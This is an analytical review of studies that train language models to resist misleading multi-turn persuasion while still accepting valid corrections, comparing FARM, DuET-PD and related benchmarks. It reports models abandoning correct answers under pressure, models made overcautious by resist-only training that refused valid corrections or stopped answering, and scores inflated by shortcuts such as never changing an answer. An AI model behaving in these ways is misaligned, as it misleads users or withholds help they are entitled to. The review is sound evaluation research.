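Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, partly on FARM, a test published by Xu and colleagues in 2024. FARM draws on different sets of questions and uses several rounds of persuasion to push a model toward a false answer. Because another team made the test, some of its material is new in more than the questions. Balanced training cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false answers from 60.8% to 22.7%.

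Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that training on trivia dialogues transfers well to other data sets. They don't claim that the model can resist new kinds of argument, though a reader might infer it. The persuaders in the training dialogues had instructions to use logic, emotion or credibility, following Xu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues reprint Xu and colleagues' definitions, so the two versions can be compared:

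| Appeal | Instruction in the training dialogues | Definition used by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Give the reason for your answer and explain why the other agent must accept it | Relies on facts, evidence and reason |
| Emotional | Give a good emotional reason to agree | Evokes feelings in the audience |
| Credibility | Explain why you know a lot about the topic | Stresses how trustworthy the speaker or source is |

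FARM's appeals closely match those in the training dialogues, but its messages differ in form, so it tests resistance to familiar appeals in partly new wording. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the training dialogues, with instructions to keep each turn to one or two sentences. For FARM, Xu and colleagues requested three concise passages and allowed made-up facts. A credibility appeal in training rests on the speaker's own knowledge, while one in FARM can also rest on an outside source.

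The main FARM results use only the logical appeal. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B adds appeals to credibility and emotion. The rate of adopting false answers fell by 16.0 points for logic, 16.7 for credibility and 15.8 for emotion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the method robust across strategies. The figures support this for the three appeals used in training, but extending the claim to other appeals would require a test with one left out of training.

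The closest these tests come to a held-out move is a bare challenge, "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which offers no argument or alternative answer. Without balanced training, the 70B model's accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the challenge. With balanced training, it was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after. The move was not entirely new, because some agents in the training dialogues had instructions to always disagree.

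The FARM average also hides large differences between sets of questions. The table gives the rate at which models adopted false answers, before and after balanced training, when the adversary used logical appeals:

| Model | All FARM questions | Natural Questions, first set | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0% → 41.8% | 51.1% → 24.4% | 31.1% → 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% → 38.4% | 73.7% → 32.7% | 32.8% → 44.8% |
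| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.8% → 22.7% | 76.0% → 9.6% | 38.5% → 27.5% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Both small models were easier to mislead on these questions after balanced training. Results varied a lot between the three training runs, so the increase for Llama-3.1-8B may be chance, but Mistral-7B's 24-point increase is well outside that variation. Practice with logical appeals did not protect the models equally on every kind of question.

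### Shared sentences and shared writers

Every DuET-PD message opens with an assertion that is worded the same way in training and test, apart from the option it names. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the reasons that follow. Other models rewrote the 1.4% that failed an automatic check, and the researchers edited fewer than 100 by hand. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the model replies used in training.

The opening sentence may matter more than the techniques. On average, across seven open models, repeating it without a reason changed 76.0% of correct answers. Adding a reason did not make it more persuasive, since the six techniques changed between 65.8% and 76.0%. For these models, much of the persuasive effect seems to come from the opening sentence, which is almost identical in training and test. A model trained only to resist could therefore do well by learning to ignore that sentence.

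That shortcut fails in balanced training because corrections begin the same way. Of the 47,208 training pairs that contain a message, 24,486 contain a misleading one, and the proportion is the same for every technique. Each technique therefore has a productivity (Niven and Kao's measure for cues) of 51.9%, barely above chance. In resist-only training, every message is misleading, so the opening sentence and every technique have a productivity of 100%.

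Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also built their own balanced test, in which half of the messages push a right answer toward a wrong one and half do the reverse. They generated it in the same way as the training data, using new trivia questions but the same prompts, appeals and two models to write the dialogues. The test can show whether a model tells good corrections from bad ones in this kind of dialogue, but not whether it can still do so when the dialogues come from a different writer.

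Huang and colleagues took the tactic names in their training replies from the experimental condition, so the names don't always fit the messages. In one printed example, the message invites parents to picture their baby's hair growing healthy and strong, but the reply describes it as using no special persuasive tactics. In another, the message analyses the wording of a social media post and cites nobody, but the reply describes the message as relying on an authoritative source.

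With labels like these, high scores probably don't come from recognizing tactics accurately. The replies also share a much simpler pattern, since every one ends by maintaining the original answer.

### Scoring well without weighing the argument

All the test arguments that Huang and colleagues use push toward a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.6%, but because the test contains no valid corrections, we can't tell whether it rejects only bad arguments or nearly all arguments. Huang and colleagues also checked that the trained model still answers correctly before anyone argues with it, which it does 94.2% of the time. That check measures what the model knows but doesn't test whether it can accept a correction.

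The safety questions in DuET-PD allow another shortcut. The right answer is always the safe option, and misleading messages always recommend an unsafe one, so a model can score well by choosing whatever looks safest. Training strengthened the preference for safe options. Before seeing any message, Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.0% of the safety questions correctly without this training, 89.0% after balanced training and 90.0% after resist-only training. Tan and colleagues report this as a beneficial side effect. It may well be one, but it complicates their main result.

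That result is a rise in accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. The figure counts all the safety questions, including those the model got wrong from the start, so it depends on two things:

accuracy under persuasion = initial accuracy × (1 − flip rate).

Multiplying initial accuracy by the share of answers that did not flip gives 72.03% × (1 − 0.9416) = 4.2% before training and 88.98% × (1 − 0.1398) = 76.5% after balanced training. If initial accuracy had stayed at 72.03%, the final figure would have been 62.0%. Better answers before anyone argued therefore account for 14.6 points of the 72.3-point gain. The other 57.7 come from the lower flip rate, and a stronger preference for safe options could explain some of those as well.

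Tan and colleagues also trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on growing shares of the data, which shows how quickly resist-only training destroys the acceptance of valid corrections. On safety questions, the results were:

| Share of training data | Flip rate, resist-only | Corrections accepted, resist-only | Flip rate, balanced | Corrections accepted, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
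| 20% | 13.6% | 64.8% | 24.6% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 10.4% | 18.9% | 80.1% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 15.5% | 70.2% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% | 70.7% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

With a fifth of the data, resist-only training did almost as well as full balanced training on both flip rate and acceptance of corrections. Doubling that amount lowered the flip rate by another 11.7 points, but it also lowered acceptance of corrections by 54.4 points. A developer who tracked only the flip rate would have seen steady progress and missed the drop in accepted corrections.

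The acceptance rates are based on fewer questions than they seem to be. The test offers corrections only on questions the model first answers wrong, and resist-only training reduced the number of such safety questions from 132 to 47. Each question is tested with seven approaches, so the final rate of 1.2% is four acceptances in 329 conversations, compared with 662 in 924 before training. The 47 remaining questions may be unusually hard to correct.

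But the academic questions show the same loss without this problem. Initial accuracy on them hardly changed (37.4% before resist-only training and 36.5% after), while acceptance of corrections fell from 98.7% to 14.4%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found similar results for trivia in their balanced test. Resist-only training lowered acceptance of corrections by 40 to 48 percentage points in all three models. In Llama-3.1-70B, acceptance fell from 61.5% to 13.7% with resist-only training but rose to 68.7% with balanced training.

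Resist-only training did not make the 70B model more resistant on this test. The model kept 50.7% of its correct answers, compared with 54.5% before training and 80.4% after balanced training. The drop is probably because some resist-only runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. On FARM, which uses only misleading arguments, resist-only training looked like the best method even though it produced the worse model. Models adopted 15.1% of false answers after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training.

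### Whether familiar tactics explain the scores

Practice with a tactic doesn't guarantee resistance to it, since both Llama models of Huang and colleagues still resisted less than 14% of the time after training. Nor is practice necessary for a high score. The researchers also tried a plain instruction to maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments. It contains no examples of any tactic, so it can't leak one:

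| Model | Before | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 34.9 points, compared with 38.5 for training. The trained model may have improved for other reasons, including familiarity with the tactics, but the test clearly doesn't require that familiarity. The instruction also tripled the resistance of Llama-3.3-70B, which training left almost unchanged. That model could evidently resist more often, so its low score after training reflects a failure of the training. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the small number of examples and differences in how the models had been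 aligned.

DuET-PD provides a second check, because its safety and academic questions use the same techniques, opening sentence and main writer. If balanced training had taught the model to recognise a technique and refuse, it should have helped on both kinds of question. But accuracy under misleading persuasion rose by 72.3 points on safety questions and by only 8.7 on academic ones, from 1.3% to 9.9%. The content of the questions must explain most of the difference. A model can often tell which option is safe, but it can't defend an answer in physics or law that it doesn't know well.

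Resist-only training had a more uniform effect, lowering the flip rate to 0.7% on safety questions and 6.6% on academic ones. We would expect these rates either from a model that refuses every familiar technique or from one that refuses everything. The test can't distinguish between them because it included no unfamiliar technique.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked more directly at what makes a trained model change its answer. They used six features, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was right, to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would switch to the other agent's answer after balanced training. The predictions were correct 96.4% of the time. Only two features had a significant effect: the probabilities the model gave to its original answer and to the alternative. Predictions from those two alone were correct 95.9% of the time.

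So the model mostly switched when it already gave the other answer a higher probability. None of the six features described the appeal, but the predictions were so accurate that the type of appeal can't have had much separate influence in these dialogues. The finding would also explain the poor results on TruthfulQA, where a model may give a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth.

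In a test on moral arguments, a model could keep a sound verdict because it finds the verdict plausible, regardless of the argument. Holding out techniques would not solve this problem, because such a model would resist new and familiar moves equally well on easy cases and give in to both where the wrong verdict is the more common opinion. Testers should therefore also include cases in which the model is initially unsure of the sound answer.

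### The strongest claim each design supports

None of these designs can show how a model handles a technique absent from its training. Shapira and colleagues come closer by testing their pruned models on some new forms of influence. The claims below depend on the reported scores being accurate and apply only to the models named or those the study trained.

| Study and test | New in the test | Same in training and test | Strongest claim |
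|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, FARM | Question sets and some of the wording | Logical, emotional and credibility appeals | Balanced training helps Llama-3.1-70B resist familiar appeals on new kinds of factual question |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, balanced test | Trivia questions | Appeals, prompts and the models that wrote the dialogues | Balanced training helps a model keep right answers without losing much of its ability to accept corrections |
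| Tan and colleagues, DuET-PD | Individual questions | Subjects, all seven approaches, opening sentence and main writer | Balanced training helps Llama-3.1-8B keep safe answers against familiar messages and still accept most corrections |
| Huang and colleagues | Individual questions | Strategies, sources of questions and the direction of every argument | Some models can learn to keep their answers under familiar tactics, possibly by never changing them |
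| *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* | Individual facts | All 11 strategies | Training can make some models more persuasive about new facts, with no conclusion about resistance |
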